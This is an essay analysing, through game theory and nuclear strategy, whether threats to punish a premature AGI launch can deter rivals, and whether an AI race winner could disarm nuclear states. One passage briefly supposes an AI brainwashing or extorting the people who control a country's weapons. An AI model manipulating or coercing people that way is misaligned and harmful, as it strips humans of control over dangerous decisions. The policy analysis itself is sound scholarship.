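# Threatening to punish whoever launches first in an AI race: when the threat is credible and when it fails

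## The race, the launch and the threat

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build an artificial intelligence capable enough to change who holds power in the world. Writers call such a system transformative AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Each competitor has to decide when to launch the system, which means starting or deploying it, either publicly or internally. Launching early may win the race, but it leaves less time for safety work. A launch is premature if the system does not yet meet a safety standard that the competitors have agreed on or that one of them has announced.

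A strong player who fears that someone else will launch too early can accept the risk, try to negotiate an agreement beforehand, or announce now that it will punish anyone who does. Strategists have studied such threats since the 1950s, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Who races, and who might threaten

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes effort away from reducing risk. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to reach AGI first and get the larger prize. But if either country has accelerated, both suffer the same harm when AGI arrives. That harm represents a system out of control, new weapons in the wrong hands, or a war between great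 powers. Accelerating is different from launching early, since a country could hurry and then hold back the finished system, but both are tempting because they improve a country's own chance at the prize while everyone shares the damage.

The two countries in this model are equals, and the only way either can punish the other is to speed up as well. Other players can make stronger threats. A government can fine or close firms under its own laws, and the firms cannot retaliate in kind. A leading state might also threaten a rival state with sanctions, export controls, sabotage or military strikes, though the rival may well retaliate. In either case, the player making the threat may be a dominant player, meaning one strong enough at the time of the threat to punish any rival severely.

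A coalition could be dominant even if no single member is, but its members may each be unwilling to act first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines twenty men held up by a single robber with a gun and six bullets. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six men. If they cannot agree on who takes that risk, there may be nobody to go first, and then no one will believe their threat. States that would each lose trade or risk war by punishing a launcher are in a similar position.

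The threat could even come from the eventual winner. A player who expects to win might say that, once it has won, it will punish everyone who launched prematurely. It need not be dominant when it says this, but its rivals have to believe both that it will win and that it will then want to punish them.

### Threats, warnings and promises

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat in roughly the everyday sense, as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. Schelling uses the word more narrowly, for a statement that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would have reason to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a "warning". For example, a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat.

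A regulator that tells a company it will fine any release of an untested model is mostly warning, since imposing fines does it little harm and enforcement is its job. A state that says it will cut all trade with a rival, or bomb the rival's data centres, is threatening, because it would suffer heavily itself. A player can, though, take a step in advance, usually called a commitment or precommitment, that makes a later action certain or more likely, even if that action will then be against its interest. If the player has already made backing down more harmful to itself than carrying out the punishment, its announcement is true information about what it will do, and Schelling counts it as a warning in effect.

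A promise is a pledge to reward an opponent who does what one wants. Slantchev points out that a promise burdens its maker when it works, because the maker must then deliver the reward, whereas a threat burdens its maker only when it fails. This makes threats look easy to make. A dominant player who is sure of success could threaten almost anything, since it expects never to have to carry out the threat.

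A threat must also carry a believable promise not to punish a rival that complies. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that "one more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him. Myerson (2018) states in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the chance that it follows a provocation, minus the chance that it comes anyway. If a rival expects sanctions with 80 percent probability after a premature launch and 60 percent probability even if it waits, only the 20-point difference gives it a reason to wait. Myerson adds that when the most powerful countries make a threat, their promise of restraint is harder to believe than the threat itself, though these countries are the best placed to threaten.

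The player in front may have reason to make a promise too. Schelling considers a nation that everyone knows is about to acquire an irresistible surprise weapon. It might want to give up the weapon, if it could do so believably, because otherwise an enemy may attack in desperation while it still can.

### Stopping a rival from starting, and making a rival stop

Deterrence means using fear of the consequences to keep someone from acting. Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something. A player who wants to deter sets up the threat and waits, indefinitely if the threat works. A player who wants to compel has to start something unpleasant, set a deadline, and be able to stop when the opponent gives in.

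"Do not launch" is a deterrent demand, while "Shut down the system you are already running" is a compellent one, which also has to settle when the shutdown must happen, how complete it must be, and what would prove it. In Schelling's account, making someone stop what he is already doing has much of the same awkwardness. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how deterrence can turn into compellence. The United States had made verbal threats against Soviet weapons in Cuba, but the Soviet Union put missiles there anyway. It could then leave them in place, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. A dominant player who discovers a rival's half-finished launch would face the same problem.

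Deterrence can also work by punishment, which threatens harm after the act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to fitting a car with cameras and anti-theft devices so that thieves look for an easier target. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, applies the distinction to war. Denial disrupts the attacker's forces and so raises the chance of defeating the attack, while punishment damages what the attacker values at home and so increases its losses.

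Suppose a rival's launch has a 60 percent chance of success and success would be worth 10 to the rival, so launching is worth 6 on average. Sabotage that halves the chance of success lowers that value to 3. A guaranteed penalty of 3 for launching also lowers it to 3, but leaves the chance of success unchanged. On these numbers, the rival should be indifferent between the two. The choice should matter a great deal to the punisher, because denial by sabotage makes the launch less likely to succeed even if the rival never believed it would happen, while punishment deters only a rival who expects it.

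### A game with three moves

A threat to punish a launch is credible when the rival expects the punisher to carry it out, either because the punisher will want to when the time comes or because it will have no choice.

A simple game shows how a frightening threat can fail this test. A dominant player, the punisher, faces one rival. The punisher first threatens or stays silent, and the rival then launches or waits. If the rival launches, the punisher decides whether to punish it. The scores below are relative to the outcome in which the rival waits.

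| Outcome | Rival | Punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Rival waits | 0 | 0 |
| Rival launches, punisher lets it pass | +2 | −2 |
| Rival launches, punisher punishes | −3 | −3 |

The punishment would take 5 points from the rival, which would much rather wait than suffer it. But once the rival has launched, the punisher gets −2 if it does nothing and −3 if it punishes, so it does nothing. The rival can work this out in advance, so it expects 0 from waiting and +2 from launching, and it launches. The threat is therefore empty, and the punisher ends with −2 whether or not it makes the threat at the start.

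Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction. It finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every player would be choosing its best option from each point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose the rival waits because it believes it would be punished for launching. The punisher then never has to carry out its threat, and neither player gains by changing its plan alone. These plans meet the weaker condition of a Nash equilibrium, but backward induction rules them out because the punisher would not carry out the threat if the rival launched.

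A threat can change one of these numbers. Suppose a punisher that threatens and then does nothing loses 2 extra points, perhaps in reputation. Letting the launch pass now leaves it with −4, so it prefers to punish at −3. The rival would get −3 by launching, so it waits. The punisher gets 0 by threatening and would have got −2 by staying silent, so it threatens and never has to punish. If it lost only half a point by breaking its word, it would still let the launch pass, and would end up half a point worse off than if it had stayed silent. Schelling works through matrices in which a threat changes the payoffs in this way. He also remarks that nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves like this, which is the source of most problems with real threats.

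In this game, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than the rival. The rival compares being punished with waiting, and the punisher compares punishing with backing down, so neither needs to compare its own losses with the other's. Slantchev illustrates this with a toy version of the Cuban crisis in which the Americans would lose 10 in a war and the Soviets only 5. The Americans would still fight if the Soviets ran the American blockade, because they would lose 15 by letting them through. The Soviets still back down, because they lose only 2 by doing so.

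The order of moves matters more than how much each side would suffer. Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to act before the other side makes it, because nobody has yet committed to retaliate and retaliation would serve no purpose. A dominant player who waits until the race is nearly over to announce its policy may be too late to deter anyone.

### When the punishment falls

Punishment can reach a launcher at three different times, and the game above describes only one of them.

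The earliest time to punish is before the launch is complete. The punisher learns of some decisive step, such as a very large training run, and acts against it by sabotage or harsher means. This is partly denial, and it makes the threat much more credible because stopping the launch would spare the punisher the loss it fears. Schelling notes that if an aggressive move takes time, a defender can still show that the threat is in force after the move has begun. A move completed in a single step leaves no second chance to do so. Early punishment therefore requires a launch that is slow and visible enough for someone to interrupt.

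Punishment can also come after the launch but before anyone has won the race, which is the case the three-move game describes. The launcher has its system running, and others can still hurt it through trade, law or force, but they can no longer prevent the launch. Schelling justifies reprisals on the grounds that they leave the offender with a net loss and so weaken the incentive to offend again. That is a good reason to punish a company that will release another model next year, but a much weaker one if this launch settles the race, because there may be no later launch to deter.

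The last option is to punish after the race is over. If another player has overtaken the launcher and won, that winner may lose little by punishing the launcher, but there is no longer a race in which to deter anyone. If the launch has ended in a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms the launcher and everyone else alike, punishment can add little to the launcher's losses. If the launcher has won, it may hold a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition can resist or punish it.

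The central difficulty with threatening to punish whoever launches first is that the first to launch may win the race, leaving nobody able to punish it. Abraham and colleagues include a version of this problem in their model when they let two countries choose their pace repeatedly. They consider a rule under which both countries keep to the slower pace until one cheats, after which both accelerate for good. In an ordinary repeated game, the prospect of permanent acceleration can deter cheating. But the arrival of AGI ends this game, and it can come in any round. If the chance of its arrival is one in ten per round, then one time in ten the race ends in the same round that somebody cheats, before the punishment can start.

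The same thing can happen in the three-move game, even if the punisher is certain to carry out its threat. Suppose a launch has a one-in-four chance of giving the rival a decisive advantage worth 10 points, and otherwise the punisher retaliates and the rival ends up with −3. On average, launching is worth 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25 points. Waiting is worth 0, so the rival launches even though it fully believes the threat.

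## Why players launch early, and how large a penalty would stop them

In the three-move game, launching was worth 2 points to the rival, but the game didn't specify where those points came from. A punisher needs to know, because the penalty has to outweigh them. It also needs to know why the risk of catastrophe doesn't already deter the rival, since launching an unsafe system endangers the launcher along with everyone else.

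Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that players launch early because waiting does not protect them from a catastrophe that somebody else causes.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan's model has two players, each able to launch an AGI. Whoever launches is the leader and the other is the follower. Launching costs the leader I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it works as its makers intend, and it is then worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

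- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The preemption threshold is then 20. If V is 60, launching gives the leader 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, while following gives −50, so launching is better by 20. If the catastrophe were ten times worse (D = 1,000), the payoffs would be −480 and −500, and launching would still be better by 20.

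If nobody launches, each player gets 0. A player who was sure that nobody else would launch would therefore do so only if V exceeded 120, Tan's survival threshold. When V is between 20 and 120, players launch even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the survival threshold but not the preemption threshold. With D at 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

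Tan also finds that a planner who cared about both players would wait to launch until V reaches 220, because the planner counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player.

| Threshold | What launching is compared with | Formula when S = 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | The rival launches instead | I/π | 20 |
| Survival | Nobody launches | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 120 |
| Social | Nobody launches, counting both players' losses | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 220 |

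Even 220 is low if anyone outside the race would suffer too, since the planner counts only the two racers.

Safety research raises π in this model, quickly at first and then more slowly. On Tan's curve, if some amount of research brings π to 0.5, doubling that amount brings it to 0.75. At 0.75, the three thresholds fall to about 13, 47 and 80. Research narrows the suicide region considerably, but it also lowers the value at which players begin to preempt, because a safer launch is more likely to win.

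Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, and D the harm from retaliation. A state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0 and D reduces only the value of attacking. The threshold for striking is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 120 with the numbers above and 1,000 if π is only 0.1. Tan attributes the difference to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which the loser of an AGI race would not have.

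But the nuclear formula is the same as the one for the survival threshold. In the algebra, the two cases differ in what a player expects to happen if it waits.

### If the rival might wait too

Tan defines the follower as a player whose rival has launched. The catastrophe cancels out of a player's choice between launching and waiting only if the player is sure that its rival will launch at the same level of risk if it waits.

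Suppose instead that the rival launches with some probability, and that otherwise nobody does. If that probability is 90 percent, the player launches once V passes 30. The threshold rises to 70 at 50 percent and returns to 120 at zero. Fear of catastrophe does restrain a player who thinks its rival might hold back, and the restraint grows with D.

Tan allows that the player in front can go back to the survival threshold if monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to launch for a long time. Near the end of the race, monitoring may do harm, since a player who sees that its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first.

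Players may also disagree about who is safer. If a player puts its own chance of alignment at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45, its preemption threshold drops from 20 to 10. If it puts the rival's chance at 0.4, the threshold is zero and it will launch a system of any value. The catastrophe now matters again, but fearing it more makes a player more eager to launch before a careless rival. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and finds the reasoning in the public positions of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

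Waiting can also be the better choice under the same formula, because a rival who launches later will have had more time for safety research. If waiting means that the rival launches with a 0.6 chance of alignment, the threshold rises to 40. Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and omit this effect, although the full model runs in continuous time.

Tan's doubts about "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten the players into caution, depend on a similar simplification. Tan argues that such a disaster would raise only the players' estimate of D, which cancels out. But the players would probably also learn that their systems are less reliable than they had thought. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold would double because launching would be less likely to win the prize.

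The cancellation is real, but it applies to players who no longer expect each other to hold back. Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region but does not estimate V, D or π, so the example illustrates the theory without providing evidence for it.

### Two models from RAND

In the two-country model of baseline and accelerated development, Abraham and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Let A be the value of AGI to the country that gets it first, B its value to the other country, and c the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets AGI first when its rival accelerates. A country that accelerates alone then raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B).

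If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so the gain is 16. Two restrained countries expect 60 each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so it is tempted. If c is 30, it expects only 46, so in this case the catastrophe is large enough to deter it.

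However, the harm c deters a country only while its rival is holding back. If the rival accelerates, the country expects 44 − c by staying at the baseline pace and 60 − c by accelerating too. The harm cancels, as it does in Tan's model, so the country gains 16 by accelerating however large c is, and mutual acceleration remains stable.

Tan explains the disagreement by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent accelerates by default. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the assumption about the opponent. The two models prescribe the same response to any given move by the rival. They differ in whether the rival might still hold back, and neither can be used to determine whether that is still possible for the United States and China.

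A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also models the United States and China but has a more pessimistic starting point. It begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

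By Myerson's measure, sabotaging a rival regardless of what it does has no deterrent value, and it may even give a cautious country more reason to hurry.

### The most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets each player decide how much risk to take, which neither RAND model does. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the player with the loosest restrictions crosses a danger threshold that nobody knows.

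The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so any player who is more careful gives up strength without making anyone safer. That player therefore relaxes its restrictions until they are just as loose. In any equilibrium where no player randomises, all players are equally reckless, and the player who most wants to win sets the level.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Polborn gives an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness and the keenest player values victory at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two players and a moderately decisive contest, the formula gives a catastrophe probability of about 7 percent in the safest equilibrium, rising to about 42 percent if the contest is ten times as responsive to strength. Past some level of decisiveness, the only equilibrium is one in which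 no player shows any restraint.

Fear restrains players somewhat, because anyone who goes beyond the common level adds to the danger. But in a contest that rewards small advantages, the incentive to get ahead outweighs that fear, even for players who care little about the prize. A punisher therefore achieves nothing by deterring only the cautious players, because the boldest player still sets the pace and the others follow.

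Polborn also finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors, provided that the player keenest to win values victory no more than it fears catastrophe. With more players, being slightly more reckless is less likely to put a player ahead of all the others.

This result may not be robust. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Tan's cancellation also applies among these companies. Dziuda, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so firms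 "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In the same model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace gives its competitors a reason to slow down as well.

### How much the launcher would have to lose

Tan's main remedy is a liability that only the leader bears. Before launching, a developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The developer would get the money back once its system had proved safe. If it launched without independent safety certification, it would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

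Tan's equation describes a different rule, under which the leader loses the deposit, P, only if the system turns out to be misaligned, so the expected penalty is (1 − π)P. When S is 0, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π. Raising the threshold from 20 to the planner's 220 requires a P of 200, which is twice D. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

If the developer loses its deposit on any uncertified launch, as Tan describes, the expected penalty is the full P. The critical size is then 2(1 − π)D, which is 100 with these numbers. A certain loss of 100 deters as much as an even chance of losing 200. If the rival saw only a one-in-four chance that the punisher would carry out its threat, the threatened loss would have to be 400.

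Losing a deposit only after misalignment also adds nothing to the launcher's loss if the misalignment kills everyone. Tan accepts that nobody could collect further damages after an extinction, but argues that the deposit deters both survivable and fatal failures because a launcher cannot know in advance which kind would occur.

This is only partly convincing. Suppose the launcher thinks that half of all possible failures would leave nobody alive. A deposit of 200 that it forfeits only after failure then deters it as much as a deposit of 100 would if every failure left survivors. A deposit forfeited on any uncertified launch loses less of its deterrent effect, because a launcher who succeeds also forfeits it.

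Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums still help. A guaranteed loss of 40 would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 100. For disasters that are severe but survivable, players might be able to post the full amount.

All these figures are based on the planner's threshold, above which Tan's planner would be willing to launch too. To stop a particular launch when the winner takes everything and the penalty is certain, the penalty must instead exceed πV − I, the launcher's expected gain from leading rather than following. This formula does not include the cost of catastrophe. The penalty must exceed 20 for a system worth 60, and 490 for a system worth 1,000.

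Even this penalty may be too small. Tan describes defeat in the race as a loss of sovereignty, and in the policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, states regard certain defeat as worse than a high probability of catastrophe. But in the equations, a follower whose rival succeeds gets 0, the same as if there had been no race. If the follower instead lost 100 points when its rival succeeded, the penalty needed to stop a launch worth 60 would rise from 20 to 70.

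Tan's other remedy is to make losing less bad. Under a "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, the winner promises in advance to share its gains. In Tan's model this raises S. With the numbers above, the preemption threshold is only 40 if the loser gets a quarter of the prize and 100 if it gets two fifths, and it reaches 220 when S is about 0.45. The winner must therefore be willing to give away almost half of what it has won, and nobody can make it keep its promise if it holds a decisive advantage.

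Tan would use both remedies together, since a developer facing a heavy liability might still pay it as the price of total dominance.

### A cost that falls on the launcher alone

The deposit can deter a country from launching first where fear of catastrophe fails, because the follower does not pay the deposit but would share the harm of a catastrophe. In the example built on the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival accelerates gains 16 by accelerating too, however large the shared harm. A private penalty of 17 for accelerating would make restraint the better choice, even for a country convinced that its rival was going to race.

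A punishment's power to deter depends on how much more the launcher suffers than a player who stayed out. Many frightening punishments are weak by this measure. Suppose a system is worth 100 in Tan's model, so that launching beats following by 40 points, and the punisher promises to answer any launch with a war in which every player loses 100. A player who expects its rival to launch anyway will suffer the war in either case, so it still gains 40 by going first. Much milder sanctions that made the launcher lose 60 and the other player 10 would stop it, because the difference of 50 is larger than the gain from launching.

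A punisher could impose the penalty round by round while the race lasts. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns in the meantime. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the larger the penalty per round must be, because there are fewer rounds in which to impose it. In the case above, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is one in ten per round, sanctions cancel that gain if they leave the accelerating country about 0.7 points a round worse off than a restrained one. If the chance is one in two, they must leave it 6 points a round worse off.

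Every launch in Tan's model ends in either complete dominance or shared ruin, so if the penalty is due only at launch, a custodian has to hold the money beforehand. Even then, a launcher who won complete dominance could presumably take it back.

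## Which launchers can still be punished

In Tan's model, a launch ends in either complete dominance or shared ruin. A real launch could also end somewhere in between, where the launcher can still be punished. Whether the threat of punishment deters a launch depends on how likely the potential launcher thinks such an outcome is.

### Four results of a launch

Suppose an early launch can have four results, each with its own probability:

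- Decisive success (d): the launcher gains a decisive advantage.
- Indecisive success (u): the system works and puts the launcher ahead, but its rivals can still hurt it.
- Survivable failure (m): the system does serious damage, but the launcher and its rivals are still there afterwards.
- Catastrophe (c): a disaster ruins the launcher and everyone else.

This division is only an illustration, as are the numbers below, and neither comes from a published model.

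Punishment can reach the launcher only after an indecisive success or a survivable failure. Let P be the penalty and q the chance that the punisher carries it out when it can. The threat then costs the launcher q(u + m)P on average. Let G be what the launcher would gain by launching instead of waiting if there were no threat. The threat deters the launch if

q(u + m)P > G

In this example, a decisive success is worth 100 to the launcher, an indecisive success 40, a survivable failure 0, a catastrophe −100, and waiting 5. The launcher thinks the punisher is as likely to act as not (q = 0.5). The table compares two launchers who face the same risk of catastrophe but differ in their chance of a decisive success.

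| | Weaker launcher | Stronger launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive success (d) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Indecisive success (u) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Survivable failure (m) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of launching | 40 + 4 + 0 − 30 = 14 | 60 + 2 + 0 − 30 = 32 |
| Gain over waiting (G) | 9 | 27 |
| Chance of punishment, q(u + m) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Penalty must exceed | 60 | 540 |

The stronger launcher gains three times as much from launching as the weaker one and is only a third as likely to be punishable afterward, so the penalty needed to deter it is nine times as large.

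A punisher may be unable to impose a penalty of 540. If it can leave the launcher no worse off than a catastrophe would, the penalty cannot exceed 140 after an indecisive success or 100 after a survivable failure. Even if the stronger launcher were certain to suffer the maximum penalty in both cases, it would expect to lose only 7 + 5 = 12 points, less than half of what it gains by launching. The weaker launcher would expect to lose 17 points if it had even odds of suffering the same penalties, which is enough to stop it.

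The threat is therefore weakest against the launcher most likely to win. It is unnecessary against a player with poor prospects. If d were 0.2, u were 0.3, and m and c were the same as for the weaker launcher, launching would be worth only 2, so the player would wait even without the threat.

Deterrence depends on the launcher's own estimates of these probabilities, so a developer that overrates its system is as hard to deter as one whose system really is that good. If the weaker launcher wrongly believed it had the stronger launcher's odds, it would launch despite the threat of a penalty of 60, and the punisher might then be well able to impose it.

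The penalty needed to deter a launch also depends on how much the player values waiting. A player who expects somebody else to launch may value waiting at −30 rather than 5. The weaker launcher's gain from launching then rises from 9 to 44, and the penalty needed rises from 60 to about 293.

All of this assumes that a launcher can't be punished after a decisive success. If punishers could still reach the stronger launcher after it apparently won, the chance of punishment would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the penalty needed would fall from 540 to about 77.

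### Answering an AI with an AI

A nuclear state can retaliate with the same kind of weapon that hit it. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with, argues that AI offers no such option. Mutual deterrence depends on countries being able to build nuclear weapons without using them. But if the people who worry about AI safety are right, Ash says, building an AGI and firing it are the same action. If one side secretly builds a reasonably well-aligned AGI and switches it on, the other side cannot respond by building its own. Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff relies on the same point.

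Ash concludes that fear of disaster can restrain the players only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the figure but not the claim about retaliation. Its model assumes that the first superintelligence to come online can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Under that assumption, only the risk of losing control of its own system can hold a builder back.

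Suppose winning is worth W, losing control does harm D, and the chance of losing control is p. A player who builds while the other holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD. If neither builds, each gets 0, so the player prefers to hold back if p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have publicly given estimates of at least 10 percent.

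In terms of the four results, u and m are zero in this model. No penalty can deter anyone, but a large enough risk of catastrophe makes G negative, and then no penalty is needed. As in the model of Abraham and colleagues, the risk restrains a player only while that player expects the other to hold back too.

Ash's argument also covers only retaliation with a second AI. A state that has lost the race cannot retaliate that way, but it may have nuclear weapons, and the winner would have to get rid of those before it was safe from punishment.

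### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

Some writers expect that the winner could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example through a missile defence that ends a rival's ability to strike back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the same outcome, partly through cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's retaliatory forces. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who believes the leader's military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

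Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, argued against this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Goldstein and Salib take a similar view more tentatively in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025).

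North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but this advantage has given them very little influence over what North Korea cares about most. Likewise, an AI that made its owner enormously rich would not, by itself, protect that owner from retaliation.

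To escape punishment, the launcher would have to neutralize the other side's weapons. It could destroy them all at once, cut the communications leaders need to order their use, or shoot them down after they are fired. Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine each possibility.

Submarines are the hardest to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals except low-frequency sound. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help a launcher find them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for surface wakes, and by steering large numbers of underwater drones. But such drones have little endurance, and the launcher would have to place many of its sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The other side could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines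 through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The launcher would have to find and destroy every submarine. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous. If the launcher had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and these chances were independent, it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one.

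Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. But Russia and China can expand it again by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

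The launcher might instead attack the command network. AI would add almost nothing to an attack on some parts of it, since a bunker 700 metres underground may survive a direct nuclear hit even if everyone knows where it is. Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks, which might disable early warning or delay orders long enough for the launcher to find and destroy the weapons. Cutting off the leaders might still not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone.

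Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived, which might include hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, with less than half an hour to track and destroy them. Decoys also usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past determined governments, and wonders why small nuclear devices could not take the same routes.

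Fearon's most general argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on its actual target. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work together the first time. A superintelligent system might design a much better plan but would have no good way to estimate the plan's chance of success. AI may even make the estimate harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang with Edward Geist, who expects AI to help states hide their forces and acts of deception in a "fog of war".

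These arguments show that a launcher would struggle to be confident its attack would succeed, not that the attack would fail. Launchers also differ in how much confidence they need. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists about a strike that destroys 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal. Most academics regard such a strike as pointless because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating, while American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A launcher that shares the American view may believe it has escaped punishment well before it can disarm a rival completely.

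Fearon also leaves out the possibility that an AI could brainwash or extort the people who control a country's weapons. He isn't sure what could be done in that case, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the country's top five problems by then.

### How long the weapons would last

The opposing case rests mostly on the speed of technological change. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War partly because technology advanced slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had possessed a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines at sea, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. An AI that did decades of military research in a short time might create a similar gap.

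Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, one side can add missiles for much less than the other must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the country with the better AI. That country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, underwater drones that follow submarines, and satellites that find missile trucks and detect submarines by their wakes or by laser at depths of up to 200 metres.

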